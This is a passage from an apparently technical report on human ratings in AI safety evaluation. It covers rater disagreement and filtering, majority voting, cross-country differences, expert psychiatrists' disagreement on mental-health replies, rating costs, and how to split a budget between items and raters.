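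Raters used a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't" and explained each answer. If two raters were at least two points apart, a third read their explanations and gave a separate judgement. Two raters who answered "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" had reached opposite conclusions, but no third rater reviewed those cases because the answers were only one point apart.

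Weidinger and colleagues report that the arbitrators were thoughtful and usually weighed both arguments instead of simply picking a side. The researchers did not measure whether arbitration made the results more repeatable. A direct test would be to give the same disputes to a second set of arbitrators and count how often the two sets agreed.

The written explanations also exposed problems with the rules. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story could "promote" a stereotype, whether a disclaimer excused harmful content, and whether the model was responsible after an attacker had tricked it. An evaluator can close these gaps in the success criterion by deciding each question and adding an example to the instructions. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how raters reason about AI-generated images, also reports gaps in existing rating frameworks.

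### Careless raters and sincere dissenters

Removing careless raters is risky when honest raters disagree so much. A common method is to remove the people whose answers differ most from everyone else's, but a careless rater's answers can often match other people's. Someone who answers "safe" every time without reading would match about 60% of the individual ratings in DICES-350. A conscientious rater who judges half of the conversations unsafe could easily match fewer.

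*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters on the original 123 raters, including the 19 whom Google had removed. The first calculates each rater's average kappa with the other raters. The second, CrowdTruth, gives disagreement less weight on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how likely each rater is to give the true answer and models the habits of those who aren't trying.

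The kappa filter and MACE identified careless raters best when they removed only 2% to 4% of the pool, or about three to five people. At that level, at least 14 of the 19 careless raters stayed in the data. As the filters removed more people, they increasingly removed sincere raters. CrowdTruth soon did worse than no filter, and it reduced the variety of opinions most. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters with such methods, because beyond that point the average ratings drift away from those of the sincere raters.

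The filters performed poorly because they were designed on the assumption that careless people answer at random. Most careless raters had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. In a simulation, all three filters worked well against random clicking, but most did poorly against people who always chose the most common answer.

The 19 removed raters may also not all have been careless. Aroyo and colleagues mention suspiciously fast work and identical answers as reasons for removal. Homan and colleagues add that the screening flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, although someone inspected their answers before removing them. If a few were sincere dissenters, DICES understates how much honest raters disagree.

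It is safer to filter out raters using evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions. For example, Google calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time. Test questions with indisputable answers also help, although an honest rater can fail one by accident. Publishing the removed ratings lets other researchers try a different filter. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only DICES-350 and one survey of crowdworkers had the data they needed to do this.

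Screening raters by their agreement with experts could also favour some groups over others. Mishra and colleagues studied ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. When they used trained raters' labels as the reference, higher scores from Latine and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of a more serious violation. When they used the rest of the crowd as the reference, Black groups' ratings matched it least. Filters based on these two references would therefore tend to remove different people. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced the image dataset, also found that Black raters were closer than others to the policy-based labels on questions of bias.

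### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote gives the same label to a conversation that no rater considers unsafe and one that 49% of raters consider unsafe. It also hides which raters objected. If a reply insults a group that makes up a tenth of the raters, and 80% of that group find it hateful, their objections account for only 8% of the vote.

With majority voting, the published rate of unsafe conversations can also depend on how many people rate each one. Suppose a randomly chosen rater has a 30% chance of rating any given conversation "unsafe". The expected unsafe rate is 30% with one rater per conversation, 22% with a majority vote of three, and 10% with a majority vote of nine. Two teams with the same conversations and rater pool could therefore publish very different rates, and the model would look safer in the results from the team that used more raters per conversation.

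A policy decision eventually needs a single label, but evaluators can still keep the individual ratings. They can report the majority result alongside the average share of "unsafe" ratings and the results for each group. Publishing disaggregated ratings, which show each person's answer, also lets readers apply another threshold, such as counting a conversation as unsafe if a third of raters say it is.

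There is less reason to preserve disagreement between raters when it is known to come from a mistake. If a rater misses the malicious line in a piece of code, keeping that answer as a "perspective" would only make the evaluation less accurate. Raters' written explanations can help distinguish such mistakes from differences in values, but they take time to collect and read.

### Ratings from several countries

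Safety datasets rarely record enough about their raters to compare countries properly. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They then looked for items that raters from one cultural group would probably call unsafe but all other groups called safe. The groups came from the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

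About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets. In DICES-990, 130 of 990 conversations (13.1%) did. Only raters in India objected to 107 of them, and only raters in the US objected to the other 23. A team that hired only US raters would probably have labelled those 107 conversations safe.

However, the definition is easy to meet. For each group, the method estimates the probability that a majority would call the item unsafe, multiplies it by the probability that the other groups would disagree, and flags the item if the result exceeds 0.5. If two of three raters in one group say "unsafe" and none of three in another does, the result is 0.69 × 0.94 = 0.64, so the item is flagged. Small groups can therefore produce flags by chance, though this is less of a concern in DICES-990, which has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the overall share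 of flagged items from about 10% to about 3%.

Treating these items as missed dangers also assumes that an item should count as unsafe if one group objects to it. A company might accept that rule for insults aimed at the group, but not for every political or religious disagreement.

Raters differ widely even within one region. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.087 in the Chinese-influenced countries of East Asia to 0.143 in North America. Several regional differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but agreement between North Americans and people elsewhere was 0.110, not far below agreement among North Americans.

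Agreement also depends on the type of question. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers in each country checked proposed test items. On nine yes-or-no questions about whether an item was valid, average agreement was between 92.7% and 98.1%. On graded questions, such as how culturally sensitive an item was, chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.5. *XL-SafetyBench* dropped any item that either speaker rejected on a yes-or-no question.

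Recruiting locally doesn't guarantee a representative group. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for several Asian countries, asks raters to judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately and to consult written standards in borderline cases. All of its Hindi-speaking raters identified as Hindu, so their answers can't show how Indian Muslims or Christians would judge the same replies. Commercial providers supplied most of the raters, while partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh recruited volunteers. If ratings from Pakistan and India differ, the cause could be culture, religion or how each group was recruited.

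## Using experts to judge safety

Evaluators pay for experts because a layperson often can't tell whether technical output, such as a recipe for explosives, is dangerous. The danger can be even harder to spot in mental health, because a harmful reply may sound kind.

### What laypeople miss

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people in distress. The study looked for endorsement, in which a reply agrees with the poster's account of who or what is to blame. Endorsement may be reasonable, but it can also harden a mistaken belief. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme used a form to check 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited online filled in a simplified version of the form, with about three adults per reply.

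Both trained raters marked endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of laypeople noticed it in 18 of them, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). When neither trained rater saw endorsement, the lay majority reported it 14% of the time. Laypeople found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement.

Errors like these can hide behind a plausible total. If 20% of replies truly contain endorsement, the laypeople would report

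0.60 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.232, or 23%.

That rate is close to the true one, but nearly half of the flagged replies would be false alarms and 40% of the real cases would be missed, so a developer couldn't rely on the list to decide which replies to fix.

The two trained raters did not always agree either. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the writer but only 0.40 on endorsement, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. They agreed least on endorsement, which was also the behaviour laypeople missed most often.

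### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether fully qualified specialists agree. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of the messages. Three psychiatrists then scored all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote each reply.

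Before starting, the psychiatrists held a 90-minute calibration session in which they went through the scales, practised on spare replies and discussed their differences. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the single-rater ICC, which measures how well they agreed after the session.

| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
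| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight values are below 0.40, the bottom of the "fair" range on the scale the researchers used, so a medical degree clearly doesn't guarantee agreement. The values are also no higher than the ICCs of Chi's laypeople, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, but the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

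Jafari and colleagues also compared how much the three psychiatrists disagreed on each topic, using the average distance between their scores and the mean score. Scores of 4, 4 and 5, for example, give a distance of 0.44. The distance averaged 0.461 for replies about ADHD, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.598 for suicidal thoughts. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, although these topics made up a fifth of the set.

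The researchers conclude that experts agree least on the topics with the highest stakes, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Replies about hallucinations had a slightly higher distance (0.602) than those about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256, but the researchers report no correction for choosing this pair from the 45 possible among ten topics.

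### Three outlooks and their average

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good reply. A, a child psychiatrist, asked first whether the reply could hurt someone, and usually passed a reply that was safe but of limited therapeutic use. B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe reply could still fail if it was cold enough to make the user close the chat. C, who emphasises culture in clinical work, wanted replies that allowed for users' very different circumstances and made clear what an AI can't know.

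These outlooks led to conflicting scores on boundaries, the factor for how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and recommends professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 and reserved high scores for replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. With a pass mark of 3, A would pass almost every reply and C would pass at most 8%.

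Averaging the psychiatrists' scores can produce a rating that none of them gave. Suppose A gives a reply 4 for stating its role clearly, and C gives it 2 for having no disclaimer. The average is 3, which the rubric (the written scoring guide) describes as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice, and neither psychiatrist saw that in the reply. A developer who trained a model towards the average would be choosing a compromise between two policies, probably without noticing.

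Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews partly support this, but several details of the data count against it.

The rubric for boundaries is ambiguous. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", so a reply that has no disclaimer but also avoids diagnosis and treatment plans fits none of the five levels. C scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A scored them on the advice. They may well disagree in principle, but an ambiguous scale would have produced much the same scores.

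C's harm scores weaken the argument more. The published rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C's high averages of 4.73 and 4.78 apparently mean that C saw the least harm. The researchers interpret them as showing that C saw more harm than the others, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. If C had used the scale backwards, the corrected average for severity would be about 1.3, close to the level for likely death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe of ordinary replies from these models. C was strict about boundaries and empathy but gave higher scores on average than B on the other six factors.

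Two of the statistics are also less striking than they sound. When A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave the same reply a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so C's score hardly depended on A's. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers describe as structured disagreement worse than chance. But a constant difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative value. If one rater always gives a 4 and the other always gives a 2, alpha is about −1, even though they never disagree about which of two replies is better.

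Finally, the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so any differences in their judgments could be due to the individuals rather than their outlooks. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and check whether they agreed more with their own group than with the others.

### Whether more psychiatrists would help

Jafari and colleagues write that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve such disagreement. This is too strong as a claim about reliability. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of eight psychiatrists' scores would reach a reliability of 0.75 on active listening. Reaching the same reliability on boundaries would take 32 psychiatrists, which is expensive but possible.

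A larger panel would make the published score much easier to reproduce. The three psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If that is typical of the profession, two panels of three rating the same replies would differ by about 0.6 points on average. Two panels of 32 would differ by about 0.2. An estimate of spread from three people is very rough, but a second team with its own three psychiatrists should still expect a different score.

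The researchers are right that a larger panel can't decide whether an AI must always say that it isn't a professional. A stable average would only reflect the mix of opinions among the psychiatrists the team hired. All three in this study trained in the United States, and psychiatrists trained elsewhere might have a different mix of opinions.

The ICCs may also be low partly because the replies seem to have been fairly alike, with average harm scores between 3.9 and 4.8. ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from raters' errors. Suppose that raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the replies' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the ICC is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.64) = 0.20. If the team adds some much worse replies and the standard deviation of the true scores rises to 1.2, the ICC is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.64) =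 0.69, although the raters are no more accurate.

The psychiatrists also saw only a single message and a single reply for each item, with no history or later conversation. B explained that raters have to picture the user, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with identical principles could score a reply differently if one pictured a lonely teenager and the other an adult with a supportive family.

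More calibration might have removed some of these differences. Jafari and colleagues kept it short because they were reasonably worried that long discussions can push experts into conformity. But a team can agree on what the words in a rubric mean without agreeing on how to rate every reply. For example, it could decide before rating begins whether a referral to a doctor counts as a disclaimer.

No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. That share could be considerable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

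### How other clinicians compare

OpenAI found higher agreement when it asked experts a simpler question, whether a reply was desirable. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about severe mental health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which the company called "fair".

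These percentages are not corrected for chance, and the correction depends on how many replies the clinicians considered undesirable. If they considered half undesirable, agreement of 71% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, kappa is 0.09 to 0.28. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, an automated grader matched experts' verdicts on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

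OpenAI's main conclusion can hold despite this much disagreement, though the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. If they didn't know which model had written each reply, random errors would make such a difference look smaller. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of replies independently, which gives agreement of about 74%. If the true rate of undesirable replies fell from 50% to 25%, the measured rate would fall from 50% to about 33%.

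The largest body of evidence on experts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to medical questions. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether an answer met a written criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians' 77.5% agreement therefore gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only about 0.36.

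Very little of the disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between individuals accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. An evaluator with similar data would gain almost nothing by excluding outliers.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the user's question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, so medical controversy made almost no difference. This fits B's complaint about having to imagine the user. Evaluators could reduce this source of disagreement with little effort by adding details such as the user's age and history to test items. Most of the disagreement would remain, because the type of uncertainty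 explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas also mention MedHELM, a collection of medical tests on which clinicians reached an ICC of 0.43. The clinicians agreed with each other more than the psychiatrists did, but they were still far from interchangeable. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that review medical research, cites the same figure as a reference point for its own graders.

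### Narrower questions

The best evidence that clinicians can agree on how well chatbots handle suicide risk comes from a study that gave them much more specific questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation. The items covered, for example, whether the chatbot had clearly asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it had given the user a crisis line.

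The answers determined a rating, from best practice to high potential for harm, on each of five dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases. Mental health professionals can therefore largely agree when rating a chatbot's responses to users at risk of suicide, although none of the six was a psychiatrist.

The study differed from Jafari's in more than the form. Its clinicians read whole conversations of up to 20 turns, trained intensively and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised agreement. The researchers also worked for Spring Health and held shares in its parent company.

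The conversations also varied more in quality, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. About 31% of ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm". A second team that used the same form but recruited clinicians from several hospitals, without training them, might well get a lower alpha.

The form itself also created sharp disagreements. The most common kind, at 27.5%, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single harmful item decides the rating for its dimension, so two clinicians can agree on every other item and still end up at opposite ends of the scale. For example, if only one of them thinks "Are you safe tonight?" is a clear question about suicide, they may give the same conversation opposite ratings. Publishing the answers to individual items would show how small such disagreements are.

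Spring Health has continued to narrow the questions. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the test, attributes agreement of at least 0.77 between experts and automated graders partly to narrower questions and a flow chart that sets their order.

A similar approach worked in computer security. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from universities and industry to assess 25 threats to a Google system that lets AI agents make payments. All eight rated the same five threats, and four people rated each of the other 20. The raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat rather than choosing an overall severity, and the researchers used a formula to turn the answers into a severity band.

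Pairs of raters chose the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the band one rater had originally given. Alpha was 0.80, but its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so agreement could have been anywhere from moderate to almost perfect.

Part of this agreement may come from the formula. If a band covers scores from 4.0 to 6.9, two people whose answers produce 4.5 and 6.5 count as agreeing completely. Aviv and colleagues report agreement on the bands but not on the 21 questions, so readers can't tell how often raters gave different answers that led to the same band. The study is also only indirect evidence about red teaming, because the raters assessed written threats rather than the output of an attacked model.

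HealthBench shows that yes-or-no questions can be hard to answer. Three models classified about 70% of its criteria as normative, meaning that they called for a value judgment. "Does the reply give a crisis number?" is easy to check, but "Does the reply give appropriate support?" still requires the grader to decide what support is appropriate, which is most of the original problem.

An evaluator could split the disputed boundaries factor into three questions: whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether the user needed that help. Almost anyone can answer the first two, but the third requires clinical judgment, so psychiatrists should spend their time on that one.

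But a reply could satisfy all three and still be so cold that the user gives up, which was B's main concern. If the form leaves out warmth, raters may agree almost perfectly because they have stopped assessing something that matters. Bentley's form does cover supportive conversation, but no list can include every way to harm someone. A final open question about other dangers would catch some of what the form misses, though the answers would be harder to compare.

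### What an expert rating costs

Few sources report what expert ratings cost. Jafari and colleagues don't report what the psychiatrists earned, and Bentley's clinicians did the rating as part of their normal jobs. Crowd ratings are better documented. Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 earned at least $20 an hour, and the crowdworkers in Google's DICES-350 dataset took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that pay and pace, a rating would cost about 67 cents.

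At an assumed fee of $150 an hour, an expert would cost $5.00 for the same two minutes. A detailed form could easily take ten minutes, which would raise the cost to $3.33 for a crowdworker and $25 for an expert. At that speed and fee, three psychiatrists who each rated 360 replies would work a total of 180 hours and cost $27,000.

Having crowdworkers screen the replies and experts check only the flagged ones saves money, but Chi's results show when the saving isn't worth the replies missed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies contain endorsement. Three crowd ratings per reply, at 67 cents each, cost about $2,000. The crowd flags 232 replies, and one expert rating for each costs another $1,160, for a total of about $3,160. But the crowd misses 80 of the 200 endorsing replies, so no expert checks them. Having one expert read all 1,000 replies would cost $5,000, about $1,840 more, which is at least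 $23 for each of those 80 replies recovered. That is a small price if missing one could contribute to a suicide, but probably too expensive if the harm is mild annoyance.

A team can also use experts to estimate the crowd's error rates and then correct the total. Estimating the crowd's 60% detection rate to within five percentage points requires about 370 confirmed cases, whereas Chi and colleagues had 30. If a fifth of replies contain endorsement, finding that many cases would require two experts to read about 1,850 replies, at a cost of roughly $18,500. For a single evaluation of 1,000 replies, having both experts rate every reply would be cheaper. The correction saves money only if the team can reuse it on later evaluations with similar replies and similar crowdworkers.

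Experts are therefore worth paying for when the danger is serious, laypeople tend to overlook it and no direct test is available. If running a piece of code would show whether it steals passwords, the team should run it before paying a security researcher for an opinion. When experts disagree about what an AI *should* do, as A and C did about disclaimers, the developer should make the decision instead of hiring more experts. The developer can decide whether replies must mention that they come from an AI, then pay a crowdworker 67 cents a reply to check that they do.

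## Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

At 67 cents a rating, $2,000 buys about 3,000 crowd ratings. A team could spend them on 1,000 conversations with three ratings each, or on 100 conversations with 30 ratings each. The budget fixes N × K, where N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item. Adding items makes the result depend less on which attacks were sampled, while adding raters per item makes it depend less on who judged them.

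### The variance of an average rating

The simplest design to analyse is one in which the same R raters judge all N items, so that K = R. Rater j's rating of item i is then

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average over all the items and raters the team could have drawn, aᵢ is how much worse item i is than average, and bⱼ is how much stricter rater j is than average. The residual eᵢⱼ covers everything else, such as a rater's particular reaction to one conversation or a lapse of attention.

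The average of n independent values has a variance n times smaller than a single value. The team's overall average includes N item effects, R rater effects and NR residuals, so

variance of the mean = σ²(item)/N + σ²(rater)/R + σ²(residual)/(NR).

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the team's result and μ.

Suppose raters answer yes or no and call 20% of items unsafe on average. A single rating then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose 0.06 of this comes from differences between items, 0.01 from differences in raters' strictness and 0.09 from the residual. A rater variance of 0.01 means that a typical rater calls items unsafe about 10 percentage points more or less often than the average rater. The table shows several ways to divide 3,000 ratings between items and raters.

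| Items | Raters | Standard error | Standard error if all raters were equally strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 150 | 20 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

With 1,000 items and three raters, the 95% margin of error around the 20% estimate is about 11.5 points. With 100 items and 30 raters, it is about 6.1 points. If all raters were equally strict, the 1,000-item design would instead be almost three times as precise as the 100-item design.

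A study with three raters has a standard error of at least √(0.01/3), or 0.058, even with a million items. Adding raters to a study of 100 items can't reduce the standard error below √(0.06/100), or 0.024. For a budget of B ratings, the best number of raters is √(B × σ²(rater)/σ²(item)), which is about 22 here, though 20 or 30 raters would give nearly the same result.

A team can often avoid the dilemma by having more people each judge fewer items. Suppose 100 raters each judge 30 of the 1,000 conversations, so that every conversation still gets three ratings. The rater variance is then divided by 100 instead of 3, and the standard error falls to 0.014, lower than any in the table. The repeatability of a published rate depends more on the number of different raters than on the number of ratings per item. If some raters judge far more items than others, the relevant figure is the effective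 number of contributors, as it was for attackers.

Treating all 3,000 ratings as independent gives a standard error of √(0.16/3,000), or 0.007, which is eight times too small for the design with three raters. Treating related items as independent causes a similar error. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A red team that collects twenty variations on one attacker's template should expect the same problem.

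In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using error bars based on the central limit theorem when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if raters find nothing unsafe in 100 conversations, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though a true rate of almost 3% could produce the same result.

### Comparing two systems with the same raters

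Most evaluations compare systems, which can remove much of the rater variance. Suppose the average rater would call 20% of system A's replies unsafe and 15% of system B's. A rater who is 10 points stricter reports 30% and 25%. The difference is still 5 points, because the rater's strictness bⱼ appears in both averages and cancels when the team subtracts one from the other.

If each system has its own N conversations and the same R raters judge them all, the variance of the difference is

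2σ²(item)/N + 2σ²(residual)/(NR).

With the variances from the example and 3,000 ratings per system, the standard error of the difference between two systems scored by the same raters is 1.3 points for 1,000 items and three raters, and 3.5 points for 100 items and 30 raters. The three-rater design is much better for comparing two systems, although it was worse for measuring one. If the team hired separate raters for each system, rater strictness would not cancel, and the standard errors would be 8.3 and 4.4 points, respectively.

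The 2026 tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* distinguishes two kinds of error using generalizability theory, the branch of statistics that deals with designs combining items and raters. *Relative* error includes only what can change the order of the things being rated. *Absolute* error also includes anything that raises or lowers all the scores together. Three raters may therefore be enough to rank two models but far too few to publish an unsafe rate for either.

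Using the same prompts for both systems further reduces the variance of the difference between their scores if the same prompts tend to be hard for both, as Miller shows. If the item effects have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors in the example fall to 1.1 and 2.6 points. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) recommends shared items for this reason. Human attackers can only partly follow this advice, because their prompts in a live conversation depend on the system's replies, but they can pursue the same goals against both systems.

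A rater's strictness cancels out of a comparison between two systems only if it is the same for both. A psychiatrist who marks down every reply without a disclaimer will be harsher on the system that leaves disclaimers out. If the gap seen between the two systems varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, this adds 0.0025/R to the variance, where R is the number of raters. The standard errors become 3.2 points with three raters and 3.7 with 30, so most of the advantage of having more items is lost.

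Rating errors also shrink the measured difference between two systems. The expected measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so in the earlier rare-harm example, a true difference of 2 points produced a measured difference of only 1.7 points. The expected order of the systems stays the same, provided the raters make errors at the same rates on both.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result about comparing two classifiers, such as two automated graders that sort replies into safe and unsafe. When a team has a fixed budget of imperfect human labels and wants to know which classifier is more accurate, the best plan, if the budget is large enough, is to collect one label per item rather than take a majority vote of several. They also checked smaller budgets by computer, in more than four billion configurations, and found no exception.

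Suppose each item gets three labels, each correct with probability q. Taking the majority instead of a single label increases the expected gap between the two classifiers' scores by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is always below 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so more items help more than cleaner labels. This result can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier, or if unlabelled items are expensive. The second exception matters in red teaming, where somebody has to be paid to produce each item.

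### Simulating an evaluation before paying for it

The formula works for averages. For more complicated measures, researchers have used simulation to choose N and K. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulation method that several later papers use. It applies to models meant to reproduce human ratings, such as automated graders that score comments for toxicity.

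The simulator generates human ratings for 1,000 items. For each item, it draws an average and a spread, then draws five ratings from a distribution with those values. Model A's ratings come from the same distributions, so it is as good as a model can be. Model B's ratings come from distributions whose averages have been shifted up or down by a random amount of at most ε. The researchers therefore know in advance that A is better, and they control the size of the difference through ε.

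They then score both models against the human ratings and record the difference. To see what differences chance alone would produce, they pool the ratings of A and B, reassign them at random and score again, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the observed one. A difference is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

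A real team has only one test set, so it must estimate the p-value by bootstrapping, which means resampling its existing data with replacement. Wein and colleagues could compare such estimates with the true p-value because their simulator can produce unlimited test sets. They tried six ways of resampling and eight measures of performance. For a small difference between the models (ε = 0.05), the method that used only the first rating of each item was off by at least 0.063, which is more than the 0.05 significance threshold. When they resampled items and kept all five ratings, the smallest error was 0.002. Discarding all but one rating per item can therefore lead a team to a confident conclusion that the data don't support.

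### The case for more ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the simulator to seven datasets, mostly of offensive or abusive language, and varied N and K. Their main measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score for an item and the human score. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the smallest budget that gave a significant result ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings. On six of the seven datasets, that budget used 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, at least 25 ratings per item were necessary, far more than the usual three to five.

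The number of ratings needed depends heavily on how different the models are. For one dataset of toxic comments, 500 ratings were enough when the difference, ε, was 0.2, but 2,000 were needed at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.05. Halving the difference multiplied the number of ratings by four or five, close to the usual statistical rule that detecting half the difference takes four times the data.

Homan and colleagues conclude that the best split depends on the measure. For the measure that counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human score, they recommend more items instead of more ratings. Their results only partly support this, since at ε = 0.1 the smallest budgets for that measure also had 100 ratings per item on six datasets.

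Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categorical ratings, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". They tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 ratings per item. The table shows the smallest successful budgets for two measures when 30% of model B's distribution was noise. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches that of the human raters. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, so a model scores worse if it gives a 95–5 split where raters split 55–45.

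| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings (per item) | Total variation: ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES-350, chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code, offensive comments | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, usually with more than ten ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) describe this as good news for teams with modest budgets. They recommend more items for matching the majority and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion.

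These budgets cover too few items to be reused in a safety evaluation. At 80 ratings per conversation, 500 ratings cover only six conversations from DICES-350, and at 240 ratings per tweet, 250 ratings cover only one tweet. Such a small sample may be enough to show that one simulated model is noisier than another, but it can't show how a chatbot handles weapons, self-harm, fraud and dozens of other subjects.

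The recommended split also depends on the statistic. For total variation, the lowest p-values came with 40 to 240 ratings per item, but the narrowest confidence intervals came with one to eight. A team estimating the size of a difference might therefore collect far fewer ratings per item than a team testing only whether a difference exists.

### When the same person rates many items

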